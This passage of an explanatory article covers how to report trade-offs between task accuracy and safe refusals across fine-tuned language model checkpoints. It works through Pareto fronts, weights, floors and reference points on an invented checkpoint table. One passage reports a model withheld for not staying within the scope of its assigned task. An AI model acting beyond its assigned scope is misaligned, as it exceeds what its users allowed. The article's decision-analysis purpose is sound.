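# Reporting trade-offs in fine-tuned models: the full Pareto front or a preferred region

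## Trade-offs, Pareto fronts and who chooses

Fine-tuning means training an existing AI model further to make it better at a particular job. A team usually fine-tunes a language model more than once, varying the data, the length of the training and the steps it takes to protect behaviour it wants to keep. Each time, it saves a version of the model, called a checkpoint. The checkpoints differ in more than one way. For example, one solves more of the customer's problems, while another more reliably refuses requests for help with a crime. Only one will go into service, so somebody has to choose it. Somebody, often a different person, also has to decide whether the person choosing sees every checkpoint that no other checkpoint beats outright, or only the few that this person probably wants.

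Engineers in other fields have long faced such trade-offs. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, give the example of a reservoir, where storing more water protects farmers against a dry season but makes a flood more likely. For language models, *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) notes that making an assistant more harmless may make it less helpful, and that a precise account of such trade-offs would help designers choose between them and policymakers set standards. In September 2026, OpenAI withheld a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, as CBS News reported in *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between staying within the scope of an assigned task and avoiding "laziness"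 when the task gets difficult. The model did better than its predecessors on laziness but did not meet the company's standard for staying within scope.

In multi-objective optimisation, the study of choices among conflicting goals, an objective is a quantity to improve. The decision maker is the person or body that chooses one option and is responsible for that choice.

### Why harmless training data can cost safety

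Developers usually train a chat model to refuse harmful requests before anyone adapts it to a job. Fine-tuning then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to fit new examples such as maths problems. Parameter-efficient methods typically adjust less than 1% of them, according to Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*. Fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when the new examples contain nothing harmful. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, argue that the fine-tuned model still recognises harmful requests, but that small parameter changes disturb the narrow pathway in its last layers that turns recognition into refusal. Task knowledge, they argue, depends less on any single pathway. In their experiments, fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples raised the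 rate of unsafe replies to a set of harmful prompts from almost zero to as much as 85.7%, while accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10%. Other researchers blame a few unusual examples that push the parameters in directions harmful to safety, though Guo and colleagues found that random examples, and examples that conflict less with safety, did comparable damage. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) treats the loss as catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose old skills as they learn new ones. Fine-tuning does not always reduce safety. One of the four models that Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested started with a high rate of harmful replies, and fine-tuning lowered that rate on three of four tasks.

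### Nine checkpoints and their front

The figures below are invented. For each of nine checkpoints of one model, they show the percentage of task questions it gets right and the percentage of harmful prompts it responds to safely, either by refusing or by giving a harmless reply.

| Checkpoint (invented) | Task accuracy (%) | Harmful prompts answered safely (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 52 | 98 |
| B | 60 | 97 |
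| C | 66 | 93 |
| D | 71 | 92 |
| E | 74 | 86 |
| F | 76 | 78 |
| G | 77 | 66 |
| H | 68 | 90 |
| I | 73 | 80 |

D is more accurate than H (71 against 68) and safer (92 against 90), so nobody who cares about these two things, in whatever proportion, has a reason to prefer H. In technical terms, D dominates H. More generally, if zᵢ(x) is the score of option x on objective i and higher scores are better, then x dominates y when zᵢ(x) ≥ zᵢ(y) on every objective and zⱼ(x) > zⱼ(y) on at least one. E also dominates I, with 74 against 73 on accuracy and 86 against 80 on safety.

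D dominates H only on the objectives in the table. If H were cheaper to run than D, and the team counted cost as a third objective, D would no longer dominate H.

No checkpoint dominates any of the other seven. Each step from A to G raises accuracy and lowers safety. Moving from A to B gains eight points of accuracy and loses one of safety, while moving from F to G gains one point of accuracy and loses twelve of safety. Dominance cannot determine whether either move is worth making. That requires a judgement about how much safety a point of accuracy is worth, which the table does not provide.

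The Pareto front consists of the objective values of all attainable options that no other attainable option dominates. Attainable options include every checkpoint the team could have trained, even those it never tried. The team has only an achieved front, which is the set of undominated points among those it trained and measured. Mathematicians tend to call this a "Pareto front approximation", as in *Efficient search strategies for constrained multiobjective blackbox optimization* (2025). In the invented set, the achieved front is A to G. A better training recipe might yield a checkpoint with 75% accuracy and 95% safety, which would dominate C, D and E.

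*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes experiments on language models that act through software tools. Across all the training configurations, safety and helpfulness were negatively correlated, with a straight line accounting for about 77% of the variation. Training for both at once only produced another point along the same line. Yet the training data included output from models that scored highly on both, using the simple strategy of gathering information with the tools and then offering the user clear options without acting directly. So a downward line through a team's results may reflect the limits of its training methods, and a decision maker who takes it for a limit on what is possible will accept a worse trade-off than necessary.

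The ideal and nadir points mark the extent of a front. The ideal point combines the best value found on each objective, here 77 for accuracy (from G) and 98 for safety (from A). The nadir point combines the worst values on the front, 52 for accuracy (from A) and 66 for safety (from G). No checkpoint reaches the ideal point. If one did, it would dominate all the others and there would be nothing to decide. Ceyhan (2026) points out in *ParetoChat* that every point on the front lies in the box between these two corners. In the example, the box spans 25 points of accuracy and 32 of safety, a rough measure of how much the choice of checkpoint can affect each objective.

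*Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) distinguishes the nadir point from the worst values over all options, including dominated ones. A botched run with scores of 40 and 50 would be the worst result on record but would not change the nadir point. The extremes of the front do affect it. If the team had never trained G, the nadir point would be 52 and 78, and safety would seem to vary by 20 points, although training can push it much lower. With two objectives, the nadir point is easy to calculate because the point with the best accuracy also has the worst safety on the front, and vice versa. This shortcut fails with three or more objectives, and the team may need to know most of the front to locate the nadir point.

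The same logic applies to measured checkpoints, though less neatly. Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on school maths problems, once with a standard method called LoRA and once with SafeLoRA, a variant that corrects some of the parameter changes to preserve safety. The original model had 45.94% accuracy and 5.11% harmful replies. The safest SafeLoRA checkpoint had 49.73% and 2.50%, the most accurate one 67.78% and 3.18%, and the best LoRA checkpoint 68.46% and 6.93%. Both SafeLoRA checkpoints dominate the original model because they are more accurate and give fewer harmful replies. The LoRA checkpoint stays on the achieved front only because it is 0.68 points more accurate than the best SafeLoRA checkpoint, and it gives more than twice as many harmful replies. With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same problems, both SafeLoRA checkpoints dominated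 LoRA.

### Who trains, who reports and who decides

There are three roles in choosing a checkpoint. The first is to train the checkpoints, which includes choosing the data and settings. The second is to report on them, which means measuring them and selecting what to pass on. The third is to decide which one to use. In a small firm one engineer may do all of this in an afternoon, and may then end up using a checkpoint without deliberately choosing it. Vishnubhotla and colleagues observe that practitioners are most likely to use the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on the task. In the invented set, someone who did this would use G, which scores one point higher than F on accuracy and twelve points lower on safety.

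The optimisation literature mostly separates the decision maker from the analyst. Tanabe and Li (2023), in *Quality Indicators for Preference-based Evolutionary Multi-objective Optimization Using a Reference Point*, describe the analyst as a person or computer system responsible for finding the set of solutions. In effect, the analyst both trains the model and reports the results. With AI models there is a good case for splitting these two jobs as well, because a team that has spent weeks on a checkpoint has a stake in how its results look. NIST, the US standards agency, calls it best practice to keep those who build and use models separate from those who verify and validate them.

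Large developers have formal arrangements for some of this. Under OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews whether safeguards are sufficient and can recommend deployment, further evaluation or stronger protections. The company's leadership makes the final decision. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* requires a written justification of why the remaining risks are acceptable, including the foreseeable conditions under which that justification may no longer hold. According to OpenAI's November 2026 post *Managing frontier AI risk*, a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee the determinations.

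These arrangements separate advising from deciding, but they do not settle how many options the advisers should present. An executive who receives a recommendation to approve one model knows which model the advisers prefer, but learns about the alternatives and their trade-offs only if the advisers include them.

### The full front and the preferred region

Suppose the person reporting the nine checkpoints drops H and I, as almost anyone would. Should the decision maker see all seven that remain?

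The case for showing them all is that the choice belongs to the decision maker. How much safety to give up for accuracy is a question of values, and the decision maker answers for the result. A reporter who leaves out F and G makes part of that choice for the decision maker, perhaps without noticing. Hayes and colleagues make this complaint about engineers who combine several objectives into a single score before training begins, which they write puts "decision power where it does not belong: with the engineers". The engineers also have to guess which weights to use, because outcomes may not change in proportion to the weights. Doubling the weight on electricity, for example, won't necessarily make a power plant produce twice as much. And an engineer who stops at the first acceptable result never learns how much better the others were. Hayes and colleagues cite work on a wet clutch, which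 has to engage both quickly and smoothly. One study got acceptable results with a single combined reward, but a later study examined several ways of valuing the two objectives and found some solutions superior to the original ones.

Many decision makers cannot state their values in advance. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) describes a "decision support scenario" in which users inspect the whole set by hand and pick one option without putting a number on the trade-off. Decision makers' preferences may also change, and those who already have the full front can then choose again without waiting for another round of training.

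Even options that nobody will choose can be informative. A hospital that wants at least nine in ten harmful prompts answered safely will never choose E, F or G. But from those three rows it can learn that its requirement lowers accuracy by at most six points, the difference between D and G. If it saw only A to D, it couldn't tell whether it was giving up six points or twenty.

Defenders of the preferred region would reply that the hospital asked for a model, not for information about the ones it has ruled out. The preferred region, or "region of interest" in the technical literature, is the part of the front that fits a stated preference, such as a list of target values or a minimum on one objective. Ceyhan, who works on optimisation for a food-delivery company, notes that decision makers in business often want a single solution. Li, Liao and colleagues (2019) argue in *Does Preference Always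 Help?* that a widely spread set of alternatives adds to the decision maker's workload and includes much irrelevant or even noisy information.

Seven rows with two numbers each are easy to read, but the argument gets stronger with more objectives, because the number of points needed to represent a front grows exponentially with the number of objectives. If ten points represent a two-objective front fairly well, the same level of detail takes about a hundred points for three objectives and ten thousand for five. Few people can make sense of a five-dimensional front anyway. Tanabe and Li also point out that approximating a region can be easier than approximating a complete front. When each point requires a training run, a team that knows what the decision maker wants can concentrate its runs in that region.

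The evidence for reporting only a preferred region is limited. Tanabe and Li say that showing only a few potentially preferred solutions can reduce the decision maker's cognitive load. This is plausible, but their experiments compare algorithms and quality measures and do not test human readers. Li and colleagues concede that there is no conclusive evidence that preference-guided search is better at finding the solutions a decision maker wants. In their experiments, guidance did not always help, particularly when the decision maker's stated preference did not suit the problem, which can easily happen when the preference is stated before seeing any results.

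The two positions are less opposed than they seem, because much depends on who chose the region. The complaint that engineers hold the decision power has little force when a hospital sets its own minimum and receives the checkpoints that meet it, but it applies fully when a reporter guesses that hospitals care about safety and sends only A to D without saying that others were left out. Showing all seven checkpoints keeps the reporter's values out of the choice among them, but someone still decided to measure accuracy and safe answers. *Foundational Challenges* stresses that safety and performance each have many dimensions, and a front drawn for one pair of them may reveal little about another.

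## Stating a preference as weights, floors or target values

To set a preferred region, a decision maker has to describe it precisely enough for someone else to find it. "Safety matters most, but the model has to be useful" could fit several of the nine checkpoints. Optimisation researchers usually turn such a sentence into weights, minimum values, an order of priority or a list of targets. These can lead to different choices from the same nine checkpoints.

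### Weights

A weighted sum combines an option's scores into a single number. Zadeh introduced the method in 1963, according to Ceyhan. The decision maker gives each objective i a positive weight wᵢ, and the winner is the option x with the highest value of

w₁z₁(x) + w₂z₂(x) + … + wₘzₘ(x)

With weights of 0.5 on accuracy and 0.5 on safety, D scores 81.5, E scores 80 and C scores 79.5. D wins.

Weights are easier to understand as an exchange rate. Someone who puts 0.8 on accuracy and 0.2 on safety treats one point of accuracy as worth four points of safety. The winner for every possible exchange rate is as follows, with a tie at each boundary.

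| Value of one accuracy point, in safety points | Weight on accuracy | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.125 | Below 0.11 | A |
| 0.125 to 0.45 | 0.11 to 0.31 | B |
| 0.45 to 2 | 0.31 to 0.67 | D |
| 2 to 4 | 0.67 to 0.80 | E |
| 4 to 12 | 0.80 to 0.92 | F |
| Above 12 | Above 0.92 | G |

Checkpoints H and I never win because other checkpoints dominate them. C never wins either, although no checkpoint dominates it. C has six more points of accuracy than B and four fewer of safety, so it beats B only if an accuracy point is worth more than two-thirds of a safety point. D has five more points of accuracy than C and one fewer of safety, so C beats D only if an accuracy point is worth less than a fifth of a safety point. These conditions can't both be true. On a graph, C lies below the straight line from B to D. At C's accuracy of 66, the line is at a safety score of 94.3, while C's score is 93.

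Researchers call a point like C unsupported, but whether a point is supported depends on the other options. If the team had never trained D, C would be the best choice whenever an accuracy point was worth between 0.67 and 0.875 safety points.

*Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026), a paper on designing physical structures, gives the general theory. If all the weights are positive, no other option dominates the one with the best weighted sum. Conversely, each undominated option can be selected by some set of weights if the attainable scores, together with every combination of scores no better than one of them, form a convex set. A set is convex if a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. A handful of separate checkpoints does not meet this condition, so a team has no guarantee that weights can select every undominated checkpoint.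 *CRAFT* (2026), a paper on tuning language model prompts, concludes that a weighted sum is fundamentally weaker than searching for the front directly when the front's shape is not known in advance.

The practical effect of this varies. *Metanetworks as Regulatory Operators* (2025) compared weighted sums with a method that does not need convexity, on the task of reducing bias in a machine-learning model. The two fronts looked similar, although the weighted sums needed more attempts to cover theirs. In the invented set, by contrast, a customer who requires 93% safe answers and chooses by weights would have to take B, which is six points less accurate than C.

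An operator could also run both B and D and send each request to one of them at random, choosing D 80% of the time. On average this would give 68.8% accuracy and 93% safe answers, which dominates C and is an argument against choosing it. But it means running two models, and it helps only if the customer cares about the average. A customer who requires every model in service to give at least 93% safe answers would not accept D.

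A more basic objection is that weights fix the exchange rate between objectives. *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization* (2026) describes the weighted sum as "fully compensatory", meaning that a large enough gain on one objective makes up for any loss on another. Few people value safety like this. Someone might give up one point of safety for two of accuracy when safety is at 97, but refuse the same exchange when it is at 70. Dujardin and Chadès (2016), in *Solving multi-objective optimization problems in conservation with the reference point method*, discuss a plan to protect both sea otters and the abalone they eat. Earlier researchers had used weights for this problem. Dujardin and Chadès object that weights have no clear meaning for the people who set them, and that weighted sums favour extreme solutions over balanced ones.

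The complaint about extremes applies to a front that is a straight line, but not to the nine checkpoints, where D is selected under the widest range of weights. *Trade-off invariance for weighted scalarizations in multi-objective optimization* (2026) shows that on a straight front, one set of weights makes every point tie for best. Any other weights select one end of the line, so a slight change in the weights could switch the choice from the safest model to the most accurate.

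According to *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025), existing methods for safe fine-tuning often minimise a sum of two losses, L_user + ρL_align. These measure how badly the model fits examples of the customer's task (L_user) and examples of safe behaviour (L_align). The training weight ρ sets an exchange rate between units of loss, which do not convert directly into percentages of correct or safe answers. A team that trains with ρ = 1 therefore can't conclude that it has treated accuracy and safety as equally important.

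A team can use weights and still reach unsupported points. It can take each checkpoint's shortfall from the ideal point (77, 98) on each score, multiply each shortfall by its weight, and choose the checkpoint whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. With weights of 0.3 on accuracy and 0.7 on safety, this rule selects C, while a weighted sum of the scores selects B. *Efficient Multi-Objective Planning with Weighted Maximization Using Large Neighbourhood Search* (2026) notes that such a rule can find every Pareto-optimal solution, including those a weighted sum misses.

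### Floors

The epsilon-constraint method, which Ceyhan traces to work by Haimes, Lasdon and Wismer in 1971, improves one objective as far as possible and sets a floor on each of the others. In symbols:

maximise z_q(x), subject to zᵢ(x) ≥ εᵢ for every objective i other than q

Suppose the team maximises accuracy with a safety floor of 93. Only A, B and C qualify, and C is the most accurate of them. With a floor of 90, D and H also qualify, and D is the most accurate of the five. As the floor rises from 66 to 98, the method selects each of the seven undominated checkpoints in turn, from G to A. At 99 it selects nothing, so the team learns that none of its checkpoints meets the requirement, whereas a weighted sum always selects one, even if it is poor.

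If the team had another checkpoint with 71% accuracy and 91% safety, it would tie with D on accuracy under a safety floor of 90%. The basic method might then select it, even though D dominates it. The version Ceyhan describes breaks the tie by adding a tiny bonus for the other objectives, so it selects D.

A floor also treats a near miss like a complete failure. Lowering the safety floor from 93 to 92 gains five points of accuracy and loses one point of safety. A decision maker can't use this information if the law requires 93, but would probably want it if they chose 93 as a roughly suitable number above 90.

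*Steering Frozen LLMs* (2026), which is about choosing prompts for a model without retraining it, suggests that under standard mathematical conditions, varying a safety floor is equivalent to varying a weight. The nine checkpoints do not meet these conditions, since a floor of 93 selects checkpoint C, which no weight selects.

Floors can also guide training. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) studies steering vectors, which change a model's behaviour by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity. The researchers set tolerances instead of combining the three training losses with fixed weights, which would have required tuning two weights by hand for every vector and strength and couldn't have enforced a stated tolerance. During training, the weight on a requirement rises while the model violates it and falls once the model meets it. This doesn't guarantee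 that the final result meets the tolerance exactly, so a team that trains towards a floor still has to measure the finished checkpoint. Some tuning also remains, since the researchers chose one tolerance by experiment, taking the smallest value that let safety return close to its original level.

The quantity under the floor matters as much as the number. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, argue that limits on average safety loss can hide severe failures. For each harmful prompt i, they compare the model's probability of giving the desired safe answer before and after fine-tuning. The degradation dᵢ is the fall in the logarithm of that probability. Instead of limiting the average of dᵢ, they require that

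(share of safety examples with dᵢ > τ) ≤ α

where τ is the largest acceptable degradation and α is the share of examples allowed to exceed it. In their main experiments τ is 0.1 and α is 0.05. Suppose fine-tuning leaves 94 of 100 examples unchanged and worsens the other six by 1.0 each. The average degradation is 0.06, which would pass an average limit of 0.1. But 6% of the examples have degraded by ten times the acceptable amount, so the model fails the limit on the share.

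The safety scores of the nine checkpoints are already percentages of harmful prompts that received a safe reply. A floor of 93 allows seven unsafe replies per hundred harmful prompts, but all seven could concern the same dangerous subject. A decision maker who cares about particular subjects needs a separate floor for each.

### Putting safety first without limit

Institutions often say that safety comes first. Taken literally, this means a lexicographic order, which ranks options the way a dictionary orders words. The team finds the best score on the most important objective, discards every option that falls short of it, and uses the next objective only to choose among those that remain.

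With safety first, A ranks above B because it is one point safer, even though B is eight points more accurate. Even a tenth of a point of safety would outweigh any gain in accuracy. The rule would therefore favour a model that refuses every request, which would have 100% safety and no accuracy.

Most people who put safety first probably mean something weaker, such as treating small differences in safety as ties. If the team counts all safety scores within five points of the best as equal, A, B and C remain, and C wins on accuracy. A fixed floor of 93 would give the same result, but here the implied floor moves with the best checkpoint's safety score. Adding the model that refuses everything would raise the floor to 95 and change the winner from C to B.

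### Target values

Many decision makers find it easier to name the scores they would like than to set weights. Their list of target values is the reference point. To compare checkpoints with it, researchers often use an achievement scalarising function, which Wierzbicki developed around 1980. When higher scores are better and rᵢ is the target on objective i, the function is

s(x) = the largest of wᵢ(rᵢ − zᵢ(x)) over all objectives i

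The preferred option is the one with the lowest value. Equal weights can be set to 1 here, so the value is the largest shortfall from any target. For targets of 75% accuracy and 95% safety, D falls short by four points on accuracy and three on safety, so its value is 4. C misses the accuracy target by nine points and E misses the safety target by nine, so both have a value of 9. D is therefore preferred, even though it misses both targets. A hospital that must reach 95% safety needs a floor, because a target does not rule out checkpoints below it.

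A reference point can also define a region of the front. Tanabe and Li found that researchers had used at least three definitions of this region, often without saying which.

The closest-point region is centred on the point on the front nearest the target in straight-line distance. It includes every point on the front within a chosen radius of that centre. The achievement region is defined the same way, except that its centre is the point on the front with the lowest value of the achievement function.

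The dominance region, which needs no radius, consists of all points on the front that dominate the target, if there are any. If the target instead dominates points on the front, the region consists of those points. The following results apply these definitions to four targets.

| Target (accuracy, safety) | Centre by closest point | Centre by achievement function | Dominance region |
|---|---|---|---|
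| (75, 95) | D | D | C, D, E |
| (65, 90) | C | D | C, D |
| (63, 95) | B and C tie | C | None |
| (40, 50) | G | E | A to G |

For the target (75, 95), the number of checkpoints included with D depends on the radius. C is 5.1 points from D and E is 6.7, so a radius of six includes C and D, and a radius of seven also includes E.

The target (65, 90) is attainable. D exceeds it by six points of accuracy and two of safety, and C exceeds it by one and three. The achievement function ranks D above C because D's smaller margin is two points and C's is only one. Distance ranks C above D because C exceeds the target by less overall. With the very modest target (40, 50), all seven checkpoints are far better than the target, and distance selects G, the least safe on the front, because it is closest to the target.

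Tanabe and Li found a related effect at the other extreme, with targets too ambitious to attain. On a test problem with a curved front, the middle point was the closest of 100 points to one target. When they moved the target just beyond the ideal point, the middle point became the farthest and the two ends the closest. The middle point scored best on the achievement function for both targets. On a straight front, ranking by distance always agreed with ranking by the achievement function.

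They nevertheless recommend the closest-point region, partly because the achievement region does not always lie nearest the target. This makes sense if the target describes exactly what someone wants. But people don't mind exceeding a target for accuracy or safety, so the achievement function seems the better choice there.

A different weakness of the dominance region is that the decision maker can't control its size. The target (63, 95) falls in the gap between B and C. It neither dominates nor is dominated by any point on the front, so the region is empty. Very high and very low targets both give the whole front. Tanabe and Li advise against this definition for decision makers who do not know the front's shape. The definition is still useful when the targets are attainable minimums. For (65, 90), it gives the undominated checkpoints that meet floors of 65 on accuracy and 90 on safety.

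### How units move the region

Suppose a colleague records accuracy as a fraction, so that 75% becomes 0.75, and leaves safety in percent. The closest point to the target is now C instead of D. Differences in accuracy are a hundred times smaller, so the distance depends almost entirely on safety, where C is two points from the target and D is three. The achievement function now selects B, which meets the safety target and misses the accuracy target by only 0.15 in the new units. A weighted sum with equal weights selects A. Floors, lexicographic order and the dominance region give the same results, provided that the colleague also converts any accuracy values in the floors and targets, because these methods only compare scores on the same objective.

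The usual remedy is to normalise the objectives by rescaling each one so that its lowest value on the front becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. This can also move the region. *Effects of Objective Normalization on Regions of Interest* (Mogami and Tanabe, 2026) uses a test problem in which lower values are better and the second objective has ten times the scale of the first. The front is a straight line from (0, 5) to (0.5, 0), and the target is (0.4, 6). In the original units, the second objective largely determines the distance, and the region lies around the end of the front at (0, 5). After normalisation, both objectives count equally and the centre moves to about (0.15, 3.5). The achievement region moves in the same way, but the dominance region stays where it was.

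Researchers disagree on whether to define the region in normalised or original units. Of the ten earlier studies that Mogami and Tanabe list, four used normalised units and six used the original ones. A decision maker who has one version in mind but uses software designed for the other may wrongly conclude that the software has failed.

Normalised regions are also hard to find. Normalisation requires the ideal and nadir points, which depend on the ends of the front, and a search that concentrates on the preferred region never explores those ends properly. In Mogami and Tanabe's experiments, poor estimates of the two points led a normalising algorithm away from the right region, even on problems whose objectives already had the same scale.

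This can happen with the nine checkpoints. For the target (75, 95) and a radius of 0.25 in normalised units, the closest-point region contains C, D and E. Removing G, which nobody interested in this region would choose, would narrow the range of safety scores. A six-point difference in safety would then be larger in normalised units, and E would fall outside the region.

Original units avoid this problem, which is one reason Mogami and Tanabe find regions defined in them much easier to approximate. But using original units also involves a judgement, because measuring distance in percentage points on both scores treats a point of accuracy as equal to a point of safety. A decision maker who disagrees can fix a different scale in advance, for example by counting two points of safety as equal to five of accuracy. The scale then reflects a preference and does not change when the team trains another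 checkpoint.

### Choosing a form and stating it fully

A legal or contractual minimum calls for a floor, because no gain in accuracy can make up for missing it. For severe harms, the floor should apply to the failure rate on each dangerous subject separately, so that good results on other subjects cannot mask a high rate on one. Weights suit lesser harms, such as occasional rudeness, where the decision maker would accept slightly more harm for a more useful model and can say roughly how much. Targets suit a decision maker who knows what a good result would look like but not whether it is attainable. Lexicographic order fits few safety requirements unless it includes a tolerance.

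These forms work well together. A hospital could first exclude every checkpoint below a safety floor of 93 and then apply equal weights to the rest. Because the floor removes D, C would have the highest weighted score, although no weights select C from the full set.

For others to reproduce a preferred region, a report has to give the units of each objective, any weights, floors or targets, the team's definition of the region, and the radius if that definition uses one. If the team normalised the scores, the report should also list the ideal and nadir values and the checkpoints they came from. Mogami and Tanabe particularly stress saying whether the region uses original or normalised units. For the invented set, a full statement might read: "Achievement region on the front A to G, with a target of 75% accuracy and 95% safe answers, equal weights, both scores in percentage points without normalisation,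 and a radius of seven points." Anyone with the table of scores can work out that this region contains C, D and E.

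## Asking for preferences before, during or after the search

A hospital that asks for 75% accuracy and 95% safe answers before anyone has trained a model is guessing at what a model can do. It might ask for something else after seeing a few checkpoints. Whoever reports the trade-off therefore has to decide when to ask for a preference, as well as what form that preference should take.

A priori methods collect preferences before the search for good options begins, and a posteriori methods collect them after it has finished. Interactive methods alternate between searching and collecting preferences.

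### What the decision maker does in each order

In the a priori order, the decision maker first states a preference, then the team looks only for options that fit it and delivers one or a few. Suppose the hospital asks for the most accurate model with at least 93% safe answers. The team concentrates its training runs on that part of the front and delivers C. This takes very little of the hospital's time, but the hospital has to know in advance that 93% is the right threshold, and it may never hear of D, which falls one point short.

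In the a posteriori order, the team trains all nine checkpoints before asking the hospital for its preferences, drops H and I, and shows the hospital the other seven. The hospital doesn't have to express its values as numbers, but it must compare seven options and understand what the scores mean in practice. The team also spends compute training F and G, which the hospital may reject at a glance.

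*Experiences in multiobjective planning and management of water resources systems* (Shamir, 1983) describes an interactive method from 1971 called STEM, short for "step method". It starts by finding the best option on each objective separately, which here means A (52% accuracy, 98% safe answers) and G (77% and 66%). The hospital looks at these extremes and sets a floor on each score, say 60 for accuracy and 80 for safety. The team then searches within those floors and finds the safest model, B, and the most accurate one, E. The hospital raises its floors to 65 and 90, and the next search produces C and D, two similar models it can now choose between. The hospital has seen six models, two at a time, and the team never needed to train F.

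The hospital only had to react to results, but it had to do so three times and wait for new training in between.

Shamir and a colleague used a variant of STEM to plan the water supply of a 4,000-square-kilometre region in the arid south of Israel. The plan had six objectives, including total cost, local employment and the reuse of treated sewage. People who favoured different objectives set the floors through a kind of negotiation. This process suits an organisation where the safety and product teams both influence the decision, because each team can see how the other's floor affects the remaining options.

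### From water planning to evolutionary search

The three-way division goes back at least to *A review and evaluation of multiobjective programing techniques* (Cohon and Marks, 1975), which also concerned water resources. Cohon and Marks distinguished techniques that generate the trade-offs, those that rely on preferences stated in advance, and those that help people define their preferences step by step. They judged these techniques by their computational efficiency, how explicit they made the trade-offs, and how much information they gave decision makers. According to Shamir, they recommended tracing the front by varying a floor or a weight, along with a method in which decision makers say how worthwhile particular exchanges are.

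In their 1979 survey *Multiple Objective Decision Making*, Hwang and Masud added a class of methods that require no preferences. These suit cases where no decision maker is available. The choice of method then settles the trade-off, so the result is not neutral even though the analyst asked for no preferences.

In the 1990s, researchers in evolutionary computation took up the question of when to ask for preferences. Their algorithms keep a population of candidate solutions, make altered copies of them and retain the better ones. In *Genetic Algorithms for Multiobjective Optimization*, Fonseca and Fleming let the decision maker intervene as the population changed. Horn (1997) covered the subject in *Multicriterion Decision Making*, written for the field's *Handbook of Evolutionary Computation*. Because these algorithms work with many candidates at once, they can approximate a whole front in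 a single run, which made asking for preferences after the search much more practical.

Brill (1979), in *The Use of Optimization Models in Public-Sector Planning*, thought that modellers were too optimistic about finding "the answer". Planning models leave out important considerations, so the best plan may be dominated in the model. People's preferences can also be so irregular that several quite different plans are each preferred to any similar plan, and a search that gradually improves one plan will stop at whichever of these it reaches first. Brill wanted models to produce real alternatives that planners could evaluate, develop and use as a source of new ideas.

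Brill's argument usually supports showing people more options, but it also counts against treating the front as complete. Suppose H was trained on data the hospital has permission to use, while D's training data is in legal dispute. The hospital would then need H, even though D dominates it. A reporter who followed Brill would keep a few dominated checkpoints that differ from the rest in ways the scores don't measure.

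### Do people know what they want beforehand?

The usual objection to a priori methods is that people find it hard to state a preference before they have seen what is attainable. Shamir gives the example of Seattle, which takes much of its water from the Cedar River. The river also supports spawning fish and a hydroelectric plant. Planners saw a conflict between the city's water supply and the fish, so they built a model. They found that one way of operating the river was close to the best for both. But no operating policy could have supported the number of spawning fish that people had originally asked for, because the river did not have enough water.

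People had misjudged both how severe the trade-off was and what they could achieve. If the planners had weighted fish heavily at the outset, they could have given up water for very little benefit.

Shamir also has doubts about asking for preferences in great detail. He discusses a method of questioning someone to build a complete mathematical account of their values. Another researcher had used it to choose one of ten sites for a power-storage plant. Shamir found the method attractive in theory but thought it impractical to get the necessary answers from decision makers.

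Some preferences don't depend on what is attainable, though. If the law requires 90% safe answers, the hospital knows this before training begins and loses nothing by stating the requirement then. The objection is much stronger for exchange rates, such as how many points of safety a point of accuracy is worth, because few people have had to think in those terms.

In *Comparative evaluation of prior versus progressive articulation of preference in bicriterion optimization*, Klein, Moskowitz and Ravindran (1986) used a quality-control problem to compare measuring preferences in advance with an interactive method based on choosing between pairs. They looked at how easy each method was to use, how much users liked the resulting solutions, and how much insight users gained into the problem. They concluded that analysts should assess some preferences first and then continue interactively. For a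 fine-tuned model, this could mean asking for legal and contractual minimum requirements before training and leaving the remaining trade-off until there are results to look at.

Another reason to ask for safety floors early is that somebody then has to explain any later change, even though a floor recorded before training doesn't prevent one. Suppose a company sets a floor of 90, sees that F is five points more accurate than D, and lowers the floor to 78. Supporters of interactive methods would say the company has learned something about the trade-off. That is often true, but the company may instead have given in to commercial pressure, and an outsider can't tell which happened from the change alone.

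### The cost of searching everywhere

The main complaint about a posteriori methods is that they spend effort on options nobody wants. In *Progressive Preference Articulation for Decision Making in Multi-Objective Optimisation Problems*, Rostami, Neri and Epitropakis say these methods need an extremely large amount of computation compared with the alternatives. They would like an algorithm to ignore solutions that don't interest the decision maker, even undominated ones.

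The problem gets worse with more objectives, because dominance stops being much use as a guide. Take two options whose scores are independent and random. With m objectives, the chance that one of them is better on every objective is

2 × (1/2)ᵐ = 2¹⁻ᵐ

If the objectives are independent, the chance that one of two random candidates dominates the other is 50% for two objectives, about 6% for five and 0.2% for ten. With many objectives, an algorithm that improves its population by discarding dominated candidates soon has almost nothing to discard. A stated preference gives the algorithm another way to tell which candidates are better.

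However, Zitzler (2005), in *Tutorial on EMO*, notes that decisions are often easier to make after the search. The search can also run for days without taking any of the decision maker's time. Li and colleagues directly tested whether it is worth restricting the search in advance, which is partly an empirical question.

### An experiment on whether preferences help

Li and colleagues compared nine evolutionary algorithms. Three, NSGA-III, IBEA and MOEA/D, search for the whole front. The other six take a reference point and concentrate on the region near it. The test problems came from two standard collections, ZDT and DTLZ, which have known fronts of various shapes. The ZDT problems have two objectives, and the versions of the DTLZ problems in the main comparison have between three and ten. Each algorithm had 31 independent runs in each setting.

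The researchers placed "balanced" targets near the middle of the front and "extreme" ones near an end. For each type, they tried a target on the front, one beyond it that no solution could reach, and one short of it that solutions could exceed. They measured how close the best single solution came to the target, using an achievement function with equal weights, and how well the whole set of solutions covered the preferred region.

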